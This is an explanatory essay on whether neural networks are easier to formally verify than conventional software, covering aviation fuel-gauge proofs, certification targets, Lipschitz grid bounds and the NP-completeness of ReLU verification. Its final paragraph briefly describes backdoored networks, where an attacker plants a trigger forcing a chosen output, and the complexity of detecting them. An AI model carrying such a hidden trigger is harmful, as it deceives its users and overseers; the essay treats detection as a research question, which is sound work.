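# Whether Neural Networks Are Easier to Verify than Conventional Software, and What Statistics Can Add

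## What does it mean to prove that a network or a program meets its specification?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computing system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must do. A system meets its specification if it behaves as required on every input the specification covers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proved a small factorial routine correct in 1949. Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each, and combined the lemmas into a proof that the routine always halts with the right answer.

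Most work since then has dealt with conventional software, whose logic people or AI tools write as source code. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. Since the 1990s some engineers have argued that a trained network is simpler than an ordinary program and should be easier to prove correct. Much of that argument came from aviation, as did the strictest safety targets.

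### Preconditions and postconditions

An aircraft fuel gauge is one example. Aircraft often carry fuel in the wings, where it shifts as the aircraft rolls and pitches, so the level at one point in the tank does not give the mass of fuel. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate that mass from nine pressure readings in the tank and three components of acceleration.

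Suppose the gauge must report the mass to within a stated error at every tank attitude. Engineers write such a requirement in two halves:

- The precondition fixes the situations that the requirement covers. Here the true mass m lies between empty and full, roll and pitch lie within given ranges, and the noise in each sensor stays below a given limit.
- The postcondition fixes what must then be true of the output. Here the reported mass differs from m by no more than E, the permitted error.

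Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form. For a network f, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, the task is to decide whether

for every x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds.

An input x that satisfies the precondition P but whose output f(x) violates the postcondition Q is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property. Inputs that do not satisfy P have no bearing on whether the property holds.

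The fuel gauge's requirement concerns the fuel, but the network receives only sensor readings, so the specification has to include a model of the tank that connects the two. Many real systems have the same complication. Sidrane and colleagues built their model from formulas for pressure and acceleration, together with tables of fuel height computed from a design drawing of the tank. They treated those tables as the truth. A proof about the gauge therefore covers the network and the tank model together. If the real tank has a different shape, the proof is still valid for the modeled tank, but it doesn't show that the gauge meets its requirement in the real one.

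### Verification, validation and testing

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), written for NASA, summarizes verification as "Build the Product Right" and validation as "Build the Right Product".

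Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of a program that pumps fuel between an aircraft's tanks. The program is correct if it moves fuel exactly as its written requirements specify. But the aircraft needs to stay balanced, keep the loads on its structure tolerable and supply its engines steadily, and the written requirements may not ensure this. Rushby attributes most software errors to wrong requirements, and checking a program against those requirements will not reveal that they are wrong.

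Testing and proof are two ways to verify a system. A test runs the system on one input and compares the result with the postcondition. A failed test is a counterexample, so it shows that the system violates its specification, but a passed test shows only that the system is correct on that input. A proof covers every input, even when there are infinitely many. For example, suppose a toy network computes max(0, 2x + 1) and x lies between 0 and 1. Then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, so taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing, and the output is at most 3 for every real number x in that range.

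Sidrane and colleagues computed a proved upper limit on the fuel gauge's error and also searched for the worst error by random sampling, with 63,000 samples at each fuel level. The proved limit was much higher, so either the proof was too pessimistic or the sampling had missed the bad cases. To find out which, they ran the inputs where their solver had placed the largest errors through the exact tank model and the network. The errors came close to the proved limit, which showed that the random search had largely missed real bad cases. However, they drew their samples uniformly, not as flights would produce them, so the comparison does not indicate how often an aircraft would encounter such a case.

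### Sound and complete provers

A prover is a program that takes a system and a property and tries to decide whether the property holds. It is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if it always reaches a decision, given enough time. Both terms are needed because a prover that returned "unknown" for everything would be sound but useless.

Many practical methods give up completeness to run faster. For example, a network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise, always outputs zero. For x between 0 and 1, a method that tracks only the range of each term computes that both terms lie between 0 and 1, and so that their difference lies between −1 and 1. That range is sound because it contains the true value, but the method cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. Albarghouthi calls such methods approximate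 and uses "complete" only for methods that translate the network and the property into constraints and solve them.

The fuel-gauge proof is similarly one-sided. Sidrane and colleagues replaced the curved formulas of the tank model with straight-line upper and lower limits, which can only enlarge the computed error. A result under E therefore shows that the gauge meets its specification, but a result over E may be caused by either the gauge or the straight-line limits.

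Soundness also applies only to what the prover examines. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers treat networks as if they used exact real numbers, while computers run them with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The code on the aircraft may therefore behave slightly differently from the idealised network, even if the proof about that network is flawless.

### A network as a formula

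An artificial neuron, the unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In the networks that researchers most often verify, that function is ReLU. NASA's 2002 flight-control network instead used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve.

A feedforward network arranges such units in layers, each fed by the one before, with no loops and no memory between inputs. If x is the list of inputs, W₁, W₂ and so on are tables of weights, and b₁, b₂ and so on are lists of constants, then

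h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on, until the last layer gives the output.

The fuel gauge has three such layers between input and output, of 64, 32 and 12 units. That makes 108 ReLUs and roughly 3,300 weights and constants. Each ReLU acts as a switch that is off when its sum is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no switch changes, the whole network is one linear formula. The complexity comes from the number of possible combinations of switch settings.

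Training sets a network's weights, usually by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the error on a set of examples. Two runs from different starting values give different networks, and nobody can predict what either will compute. Once training stops, the weights are constants and the network is a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input. Mackall and colleagues distinguish these pre-trained networks from those that keep adjusting their weights in flight, and the argument for easy verification concerns only the pre-trained kind. Proving something about a trained network requires no theory of training, but the proof no longer applies once anyone retrains the network. Mackall and colleagues therefore ask engineers to check that the weights do not change even while being loaded into the aircraft.

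Conventional software has features that this formula lacks. A program can contain a loop whose number of repetitions depends on its input in complicated ways, so a proof has to show that the loop ends and that some useful fact stays true after every pass. A program also reads and writes memory, often through pointers, which are variables that hold the address of other data. If two pointers hold the same address, a change made through one alters what the program later reads through the other, so the proof has to account for that possibility.

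Sidrane and colleagues compared their network with a statistical sampler, which has such a loop and draws a thousand candidate values before producing an estimate. The sampler took 26 seconds per reading on average and sometimes failed to converge on an accurate value. The network took six millionths of a second and always ran the same sequence of layers. Albarghouthi notes that even recurrent networks, which process a sequence such as a sentence one item at a time, loop only as many times as there are items. An engineer can therefore write out the whole loop before running the network.

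### Three kinds of property

Turing could prove that his routine computed the factorial function because factorial has a mathematical definition. No such definition exists for "contains a cat", so people who verify networks usually try to prove narrower properties instead.

An output bound requires the result to stay within a range. A fuel gauge should never read below empty or above full. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks score five possible pieces of advice and select the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 whenever the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away.

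Closeness to a reference function is more demanding. It requires the error f(x) − φ(x) to stay within set limits over the whole range of inputs, where the reference function φ is a trusted table or formula that gives the correct output. Zakrzewski's 2004 patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, defines both this property and the output bound, and names fuel measurement among its uses. An earlier European patent on aircraft fuel gauging, *EP 1250648 B1*, covers a proof that a network matches the look-up table it replaces.

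Local robustness is the usual choice where no reference function exists. It is the property that the output class stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input. Written out for a classifier f, a given input c and a distance ε:

for every x, if ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε then f(x) and f(c) have the same class.

Albarghouthi's example is a picture of a handwritten 7, made of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The network must give the same answer for every picture in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than 0.1. For networks that return quantities instead of classes, Cordeiro and colleagues require that the output change by no more than a small δ. The property is local, so a proof for one picture doesn't establish it for another. It also doesn't require accuracy, since a network that labelled every image "dog" would satisfy it for every picture.

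### The target in civil aviation

Proof matters to aircraft makers because regulators demand levels of safety that testing can hardly demonstrate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades each way a system can fail by its worst consequence, and permits worse failures less often. The probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The software levels come from DO-178, the industry guidance for airborne software, which assigns them by the worst effect that misbehaving software could have (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018). Rushby gives the number of objectives each level had to meet under the 1992 edition, DO-178B, which DO-178C later updated but did not rewrite.

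| Failure condition | Consequence | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 |
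| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | None |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million hours. It later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, so the target of one per billion hours applies to each condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA treats the target as an aid to judgement. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable.

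A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure by flying one aircraft. Engineers also cannot test every state of a complex system, because there are too many. The FAA therefore uses development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. For software, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the guidance in DO-178C as a set of objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that the activities succeeded. At the upper levels, the guidance includes rules on how much of the code's structure the tests must exercise.

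Rushby finds this arrangement puzzling because the targets are failure rates, yet the objectives all concern correctness, and more critical software has to meet more of them. Accumulating evidence that a program matches its requirements does not produce a number of failures per hour.

### Three questions in one

The claim that networks are easier to verify conflates three questions: whether engineers can prove a stated property, whether that property is the right one, and how rare the remaining failures are. For the fuel gauge, each question has a different answer.

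Sidrane and colleagues did prove a limit on its error. The limit was about 15 per cent in the worst case and between 5 and 10 per cent across most of the range of conditions.

Whether that is the right property to prove depends on the tank model. The model assumes a total acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, close to ordinary gravity, and sets the fuel's height midway between its values for unloaded and fully loaded wings. The proof does not cover steep turns, because they violate the assumption about acceleration.

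The proof assumes that the noise in each of the twelve sensor signals stays within three standard deviations. Under the paper's noise model, all twelve do so 96.81 per cent of the time. The proof offers no guarantee for the other 3 per cent or so of readings. The gauge may be accurate on nearly all of them, but showing this requires a different kind of evidence, namely an estimate of the failure probability. This is the chance that the gauge violates the specification on an input drawn from actual use.

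## Why did engineers expect networks to be easier to certify?

The expectation comes mainly from two arguments made in the 1990s. Researchers at Aston University in Britain, working with the safety assessor Lloyd's Register, argued that assessors could judge a network mostly by statistics. An engineer at a maker of aircraft fuel gauges argued that assessors could rely on proof. These arguments were about different networks, and the full argument for easy certification combines premises from both.

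### Generic code and learned weights

Lloyd's Register has offered certification since 1760, mainly for ships, and by the 1990s it also assessed safety-related software. It expected customers to start bringing it systems containing neural networks, which its usual methods did not fully cover. As Paven explained in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1996), a master's thesis written for the project, the company saw a new market and an advantage in entering it first, but also a risk of liability if a system it had certified failed. It therefore commissioned Aston to write guidelines for its assessors.

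Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997) reported the first results in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*. They considered only feedforward networks that sort inputs into classes or estimate quantities, which they estimated made up 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. They divided each application into code and weights. The code that trains and runs a network is the same whatever the network has learned, so only the weights are specific to the task. They compared this code to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, so training corresponds to compilation and the weights correspond to the resulting machine instructions.

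The code is conventional software, so assessors can apply their existing methods to it. It is also short and simple, whereas a compiler reliable enough for safety-critical work is hard to write. The weights need different treatment because people cannot interpret them as they interpret source code. Nabney and colleagues concluded that the weights have to be assessed statistically, based on how the network performs on data not used to train it. They thought this might even be an advantage, because a safety case, the document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough, usually sets a limit on the probability of failure, and statistical testing produces evidence about that probability.

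Certifying the generic network code once saves work on every later application, but each new set of weights still needs its own assessment. Even perfect code will run bad weights, just as a perfect compiler will faithfully translate a faulty program. The code around the network is often specific to the application too. Paven described steps that scale the inputs, extract useful features from them or convert the outputs, and noted that these can add up to a significant amount of conventional software.

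Nabney and colleagues at Aston called a formal proof of correctness impractical in general, for both networks and conventional software. Paven also pointed out that nobody can write a detailed functional specification for a typical network, because the exact function it should compute is unknown and engineers have only a finite set of noisy examples. Paven advised engineers to use a network only where no efficient conventional algorithm exists, and a specification is often hardest to write for those tasks.

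### What the assessors found in two projects

The team tried the guidelines on two real projects with software assessors from Lloyd's Register. The first was a sleep monitor called Questar, which Oxford University and Oxford Instruments had developed and which was already on sale. It read an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and scored the patient's wakefulness once a second. Questar took ten seconds to score a night's recording. An expert took about an hour to do it by hand, scoring only every 30 seconds.

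The assessors praised the testing, which compared Questar with expert scoring on 7,200 samples and included trials under clinical conditions. But they found several weaknesses:

- The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and had not defined the users or scope of the system explicitly.
- They had not asked clinicians how costly each kind of misclassification would be.
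- Nobody had studied how different types of EEG recorder might affect the results.
- The network tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and nothing in the system monitored for unfamiliar data.
- The error bars, which are ranges meant to show how uncertain each output is, were unreliable on new data.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs and providing error bars matter most for the statistical argument. A network is generally reliable where its training examples are dense and unreliable where they are sparse, so Nabney and colleagues wanted safety-critical systems to flag unfamiliar inputs. They also saw error bars as a way to measure confidence during operation. Questar did not flag unfamiliar inputs, and its error bars did not measure confidence accurately.

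The second project was an engine management system that Aston was developing with the French company SAGEM. Such systems set ignition timing and fuel injection from look-up tables, which engineers fill in by running an engine and adjusting it until they are satisfied. The tables typically divide each input into 16 bands and have many gaps. Simple interpolation between the measured values produces control surfaces with sharp kinks, and the project aimed to replace it with a network.

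The assessors found that the developers had not fully specified the required performance or ranked their objectives. Findings from the early data analysis were scattered across notebooks. The developers had also assumed that the noise in the data was normally distributed with constant variance, without checking the assumption or how much the network depended on it.

Neither project's specification included numerical targets. This weakens the supposed advantage of statistical assessment, because an estimated failure rate is of little use without a limit to compare it with. Nabney and colleagues attributed the problem to the technology being new and noted that much conventional software is poorly specified too.

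They concluded that assessors should be able to verify a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Paven went slightly further and expected the checks to be at least as stringent. The evidence for either claim is thin. It comes from two systems, a diagnostic aid and an early prototype from the university that wrote the guidelines, and the researchers did not assess a conventional program for comparison.

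### A network in place of a table

A stronger claim came from Simmonds Precision Products, which made fuel-measuring equipment for aircraft, in a US patent filed in 1999 and granted in 2002. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argued that certifying a trained feedforward network should be no harder than certifying a look-up table. The European fuel-gauging patent is based on this US patent.

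Zakrzewski argued that neural networks had a reputation for being unpredictable because people confused training with operation. Once the weights are fixed, a network is one way to compute a function of several variables. A look-up table is another, and the aviation industry already understood and accepted tables. Zakrzewski reasoned that if a regulator can certify the table, it should be able to certify a network that does the same job.

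Engineers had a practical reason to replace tables with networks, which can be much smaller. A table stores the function's value at regularly spaced points and interpolates between them, so each added input multiplies its size. A table with five inputs and 21 points along each has about 4.08 million entries, while a network with five inputs and one layer of 20 units has only 141 weights and constants.

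For certification, Zakrzewski saw only one real difference between a neural network and a lookup table. An interpolated value always lies between the lowest and highest of the surrounding table entries, so an engineer can find the table's range by reading its entries. An engineer can't read a network's range as directly from its weights. The network's output might be correct at two neighbouring test points and still rise or fall sharply between them. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, connected this worry with overtraining, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and behaves badly elsewhere.

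### Bounds between the test points

The method in the patent rules out such surprises with a Lipschitz constant, a number K that limits how fast the output can change. For any two inputs v and z, it guarantees that

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K ‖v − z‖,

where ‖v − z‖ is the distance between the inputs. Zakrzewski showed how to compute K from the weights. For a network with one layer of units between input and output, one of the formulas is

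K = s × (|a₁| ‖w₁‖ + |a₂| ‖w₂‖ + …).

Here w₁ is the list of weights leading into the first unit, a₁ is the weight leading from that unit to the output, and so on for the other units. The number s is the steepest slope of the unit's nonlinear function, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. The formula gives a conservative K because it assumes that every unit is at its steepest and that they all push the output in the same direction. Zakrzewski noted that engineers can get a smaller K by calculating it separately for each small region.

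With K in hand, the procedure has five steps:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input. Together the limits define a box that contains every permitted input.
2. Divide each side of the box into equal intervals, which cuts the box into small cells.
3. Run the network at every corner of every cell.
4. For each cell, average the outputs at its corners, then add and subtract K × D. D is the largest value, over all points in the cell, of a point's average distance from the corners.
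5. Take the lowest of the lower bounds and the highest of the upper bounds. The output stays between these two numbers throughout the box.

Suppose a network has one input and K = 2, and its output is 0.50 at the left end of an interval of width 0.1 and 0.56 at the right end. The average of these outputs is 0.53. Any point in the interval is on average 0.05 from the two ends, so K × D = 0.10, and the output must be within 0.10 of the average, between 0.43 and 0.63. The upper bound can be checked directly, since a line rising from 0.50 at the steepest permitted slope meets a line falling at that slope to 0.56 at a height of 0.63.

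These bounds are sound, but the network's output may never come near them. An engineer who needs tighter bounds can add test points. If the output halfway along the interval is 0.53, the same calculation on each half narrows the overall range to between 0.465 and 0.595.

### Bounds on the error

To show that the network matches the table φ, the engineer needs limits on the error f(x) − φ(x).

Suppose the table rises in a straight line from 0.51 to 0.55 over the same interval. The network is then 0.01 too low at the left end and 0.01 too high at the right. The table has a slope of 0.4, so the error can change at a rate of at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The calculation above limits the error only to ±0.12, even though the network is within 0.01 of the table at both test points.

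Zakrzewski improved on this by using slopes as well as values. Where a network follows a table closely, the two rise and fall together, so the slope of the error is small even if both functions are steep. A second constant, K′, limits how fast a slope can change. The upper bound on the error in a cell is then

ē + G × D + ½ (K′ of the network + K′ of the table) × D₂,

where ē is the average error at the corners, G is the steepest slope of the error from any corner into the cell, and D₂ is the largest average squared distance from the corners. The lower bound has the same form.

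Suppose the network in the example has a slope of 0.6 at both ends and a K′ of 8. The slope of the error at each end is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average error is zero, D₂ is 0.005, and the table's K′ is zero because the table is a straight line here. The limit is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 + ½ × 8 × 0.005 = 0.03, a quarter of the previous limit, with no extra test points.

Once engineers have such limits for every cell, they know the largest possible difference between the network and the table. If that difference is small enough, the reasons for trusting the table apply to the network too. Zakrzewski assumed that the table was already certified and its values true, so the proof would not detect a mistake in the table.

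### Noisy sensors

A table gives the right answer for each input, but a fuel gauge that works from noisy sensors has no such answer to compare with, because the same readings could come from slightly different amounts of fuel. The readings also depend on one another, so many combinations of values within the sensors' ranges could never occur.

Zakrzewski handled both problems by building the grid over the state of the tank instead of over the sensor readings. In the patent's example, the state has five variables: two attitude angles, fuel height, fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. For each state, a computer model calculates the readings the sensors should produce and the true fuel mass. The engineer runs the network on the modeled readings and compares its estimate with the modeled mass.

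Sensor noise then adds K times the largest possible noise to the error limits, and a finer grid cannot reduce this part. The result also depends on the model, as did the later proof by Sidrane and colleagues on theirs. Zakrzewski acknowledged that a regulator might have to certify the model and the physical sensors along with the network. The calculations also assumed exact arithmetic, though Zakrzewski did not expect rounding to cause serious trouble in networks of moderate size.

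*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the approach to networks built from polynomials, again as replacements for look-up tables. It reported that the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on the method for use on flight-control networks.

Others at the time were less optimistic. *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) reviewed research relevant to NASA projects and nuclear engineering, and argued that networks did not fit existing ways of developing and certifying software. This was partly because some networks keep learning during operation, a case Zakrzewski had excluded. But the paper also argued that the usual practice of testing a network on data similar to its training data was not enough for complex safety-critical systems, and it found that no verification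 technique had yet become dominant. The objection to testing also applies to networks with fixed weights. The grid method answers it for networks that replace tables, as long as the grid is small enough to compute.

### How fast the grid grows

The number of test points multiplies with every new variable. With 21 points along each axis, a grid over n variables has 21ⁿ points. In a 2004 patent application, Zakrzewski worked out the consequences for a computer that makes 20 million comparisons a second:

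| Variables | Test points | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | About 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | Just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | More than 400 billion years |

Even a computer a thousand times faster would take more than 400 million years for the 20 variables at the bottom of the table. Halving the grid spacing in the ten-variable case raises the time from ten days to about 21 years. Tight limits on the error may require a fine grid, so even ten variables can be too many.

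This is why it helps to build the grid over the state of the tank. The gauge that Sidrane and colleagues verified has twelve sensor inputs, and a grid over all twelve would have about 7 × 10¹⁵ points, which would take almost 12 years to compute at the same speed. A grid over five state variables takes a fraction of a second.

Paven had described the same growth in training data. If engineers divide each of ten inputs into ten ranges and want at least one example of every combination, they need ten billion examples, while a typical project had fewer than 10,000. A grid is easier to extend than a collection of real measurements, because a computer can generate the test points and the correct answers. But the grid still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Zakrzewski proposed random testing in the 2004 application for cases where it becomes too large.

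### The argument in six premises

Neither source relied on all of the following premises. Zakrzewski's proof needs the two about fixed weights and loops and the two about a reference function and few inputs, while the Aston argument rests mainly on generic code and probabilistic targets. Put together, they make the strongest case for easy certification:

1. The weights are fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output.
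2. The network has no loops, so every calculation follows the same finite sequence of steps.
3. The code that runs the network is small and generic, so assessors can check it by conventional methods and reuse the result.
4. A trusted reference function exists, so engineers can state exactly what the network should compute.
5. The network has few inputs, or its inputs depend on few underlying variables, so a grid can cover them all.
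6. The safety target is a probability, so statistical evidence about the weights is relevant.

The premises about fixed weights and loops hold for feedforward networks of any size, provided they stop learning before use. The premise about generic code holds for the network itself, but not for the software that prepares its inputs or uses its outputs.

A trusted reference function and a small number of inputs occur together mainly in small networks that replace tables or similar models, such as the fuel gauge and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Questar had no reference function, only the judgement of experts who scored the same recordings. The engine project had tables, but a network that matched their interpolated values perfectly would also have reproduced the kinks. The picture of a handwritten 7 has 784 pixels, and the number of points in a grid with 21 brightness levels per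 pixel would have more than a thousand digits.

Probabilistic targets do not favour networks, because a limit on the failure rate applies equally to a conventional program doing the same job. In civil aviation, such targets also cover only part of certification. The FAA's failure rates apply to aircraft systems, while the DO-178 objectives for software concern correctness.

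## Is the problem easier in principle?

In theory, the most important premise is that the network has no loops. An algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network without loops satisfies a linear specification, while no algorithm can do this for all programs. But the algorithm can take a very long time, and conventional programs without loops have the same advantage.

### No algorithm works for every program

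Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs a negative number". If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any program ever outputs a negative number. To learn whether a program P halts, an engineer could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then outputs −1. The new program outputs a negative number exactly when P halts, so the algorithm could be used to decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Similar constructions work for the other properties the theorem covers.

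Rice's theorem implies that a sound prover for unrestricted programs cannot also be complete. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as Turing's proof about a factorial program.

### A ReLU network has finitely many cases

For a feedforward ReLU network, a prover can be both sound and complete if the specification is linear. A linear specification compares sums of constant multiples of the inputs or outputs with constants, as in "the output is at most 3". The prover searches for a counterexample as follows:

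1. Choose a pattern that sets every ReLU either on or off.
2. Replace each ReLU that is on by its sum and each one that is off by zero. Add an inequality that keeps each sum on the correct side of zero. The network is now a linear formula.
3. Add the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition, and use linear programming, a fast method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to look for an input that satisfies everything.
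4. If no such input exists, try the next pattern. If no pattern yields one, the property holds for every real-valued input.

This proves that the output of the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is below 0.5, which tracking ranges could not confirm. The output is x − x = 0 if both ReLUs are on and 0 − 0 = 0 if both are off. If only one is on, the inequalities hold only at x = 0, where the output is also 0.

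A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The fuel gauge's 108 ReLUs give about 3 × 10³², and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to check them all.

Many patterns never occur, especially when the network has few inputs. With five inputs and one layer of 20 ReLUs, at most 21,700 of the 1,048,576 patterns are possible. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general limit. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n to the power h × d. For the fuel gauge, with twelve inputs and three hidden layers, that formula gives about 10⁶⁵, which is more than the total number of patterns.

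The argument must assume that a network has few layers as well as few inputs, because Froese and colleagues proved that verification remains hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

### Finding a violation is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

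In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, which expands a 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used a violating input as the certificate, but they did not show that its number of digits is polynomially bounded. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and which linear programming can check in polynomial time.

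The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula contains variables that are true or false, and clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange turned the formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

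- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If all three are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1.
- The output y is the sum of the clauses, so with m clauses it equals m when all of them are true.

One example is the formula (p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s). If all four variables are false, the first clause fails and y = 2. If only q and r are true, every clause holds and y = 3. A verifier testing whether y stays below 3 would therefore have to find a solution to the formula.

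One complication is that a network also accepts fractions. Consider the eight clauses that combine p, q and r with every possible choice of negations. Any assignment makes one of them false, yet setting all three inputs to ½ gives y = 8, as if all were true. Katz and colleagues had added a component meant to exclude fractions, but it let every value between 0 and 1 through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with an extra output for each input x,

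z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The property to verify is now that no input gives y = m with every z equal to zero. It holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended this result to the case where the only condition on the output is a single upper limit. The ReLUs make the problem hard. If their number stays below a fixed limit, Sälzer and Lange's method runs in polynomial time.

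### How much does NP-completeness rule out?

Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

Researchers often relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported. OpenAI's proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithms are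 faster than exponential but not polynomial, and verification remains NP-complete.

The disproof does affect one result about networks. Froese and colleagues had argued that listing all the linear regions is close to the best possible method, but their argument depends on the hypothesis. They also gave evidence that the number of inputs must stay in the exponent of the running time. That evidence depends on a weaker assumption, which the disproof does not refute.

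### Other kinds of network

The result changes with the kind of network and the question about it:

| Network and question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| ReLU network, exact arithmetic, linear specification | NP-complete |
| ReLU network already stored in low-precision numbers | NP-complete |
| ReLU network with a separately stated precision and a specification about individual bits | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers |
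| Search for a hidden trigger in a ReLU network | One level above NP |
| Network whose weights may vary | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, exact answer | Equivalent to a problem open in 2023 |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, small tolerance allowed | NP-complete |
| Recurrent network, exact arithmetic, no limit on input length | Undecidable |

Quantised networks use low-precision numbers to save memory and time. Rounding can change whether a property holds. For example, in exact arithmetic, x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at about 15.000003.

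*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantised networks can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers expect its hardest problems to be harder than those in NP. But Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that this extra difficulty requires both a specification about individual bits and a precision given as a separate number, so low precision alone does not cause it. A precision of one million bits takes only seven digits to write down, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. Verifying a network already stored at its working precision remains NP-complete.

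Uncertain weights have a larger effect. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied networks whose weights may vary within small ranges, for instance because radiation has damaged the memory. Verification then becomes ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This happens even without ReLUs, because an unknown weight multiplies an unknown value and the problem is no longer linear. The premise that weights are fixed therefore matters for the proof as well as for predictable behaviour.

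Wurm also considered backdoors, where an attacker plants a trigger that forces a chosen output whatever the rest of the input is. Finding a backdoor means showing that some trigger works for all inputs, and this combination of "some" and "all" puts the problem one level above NP.

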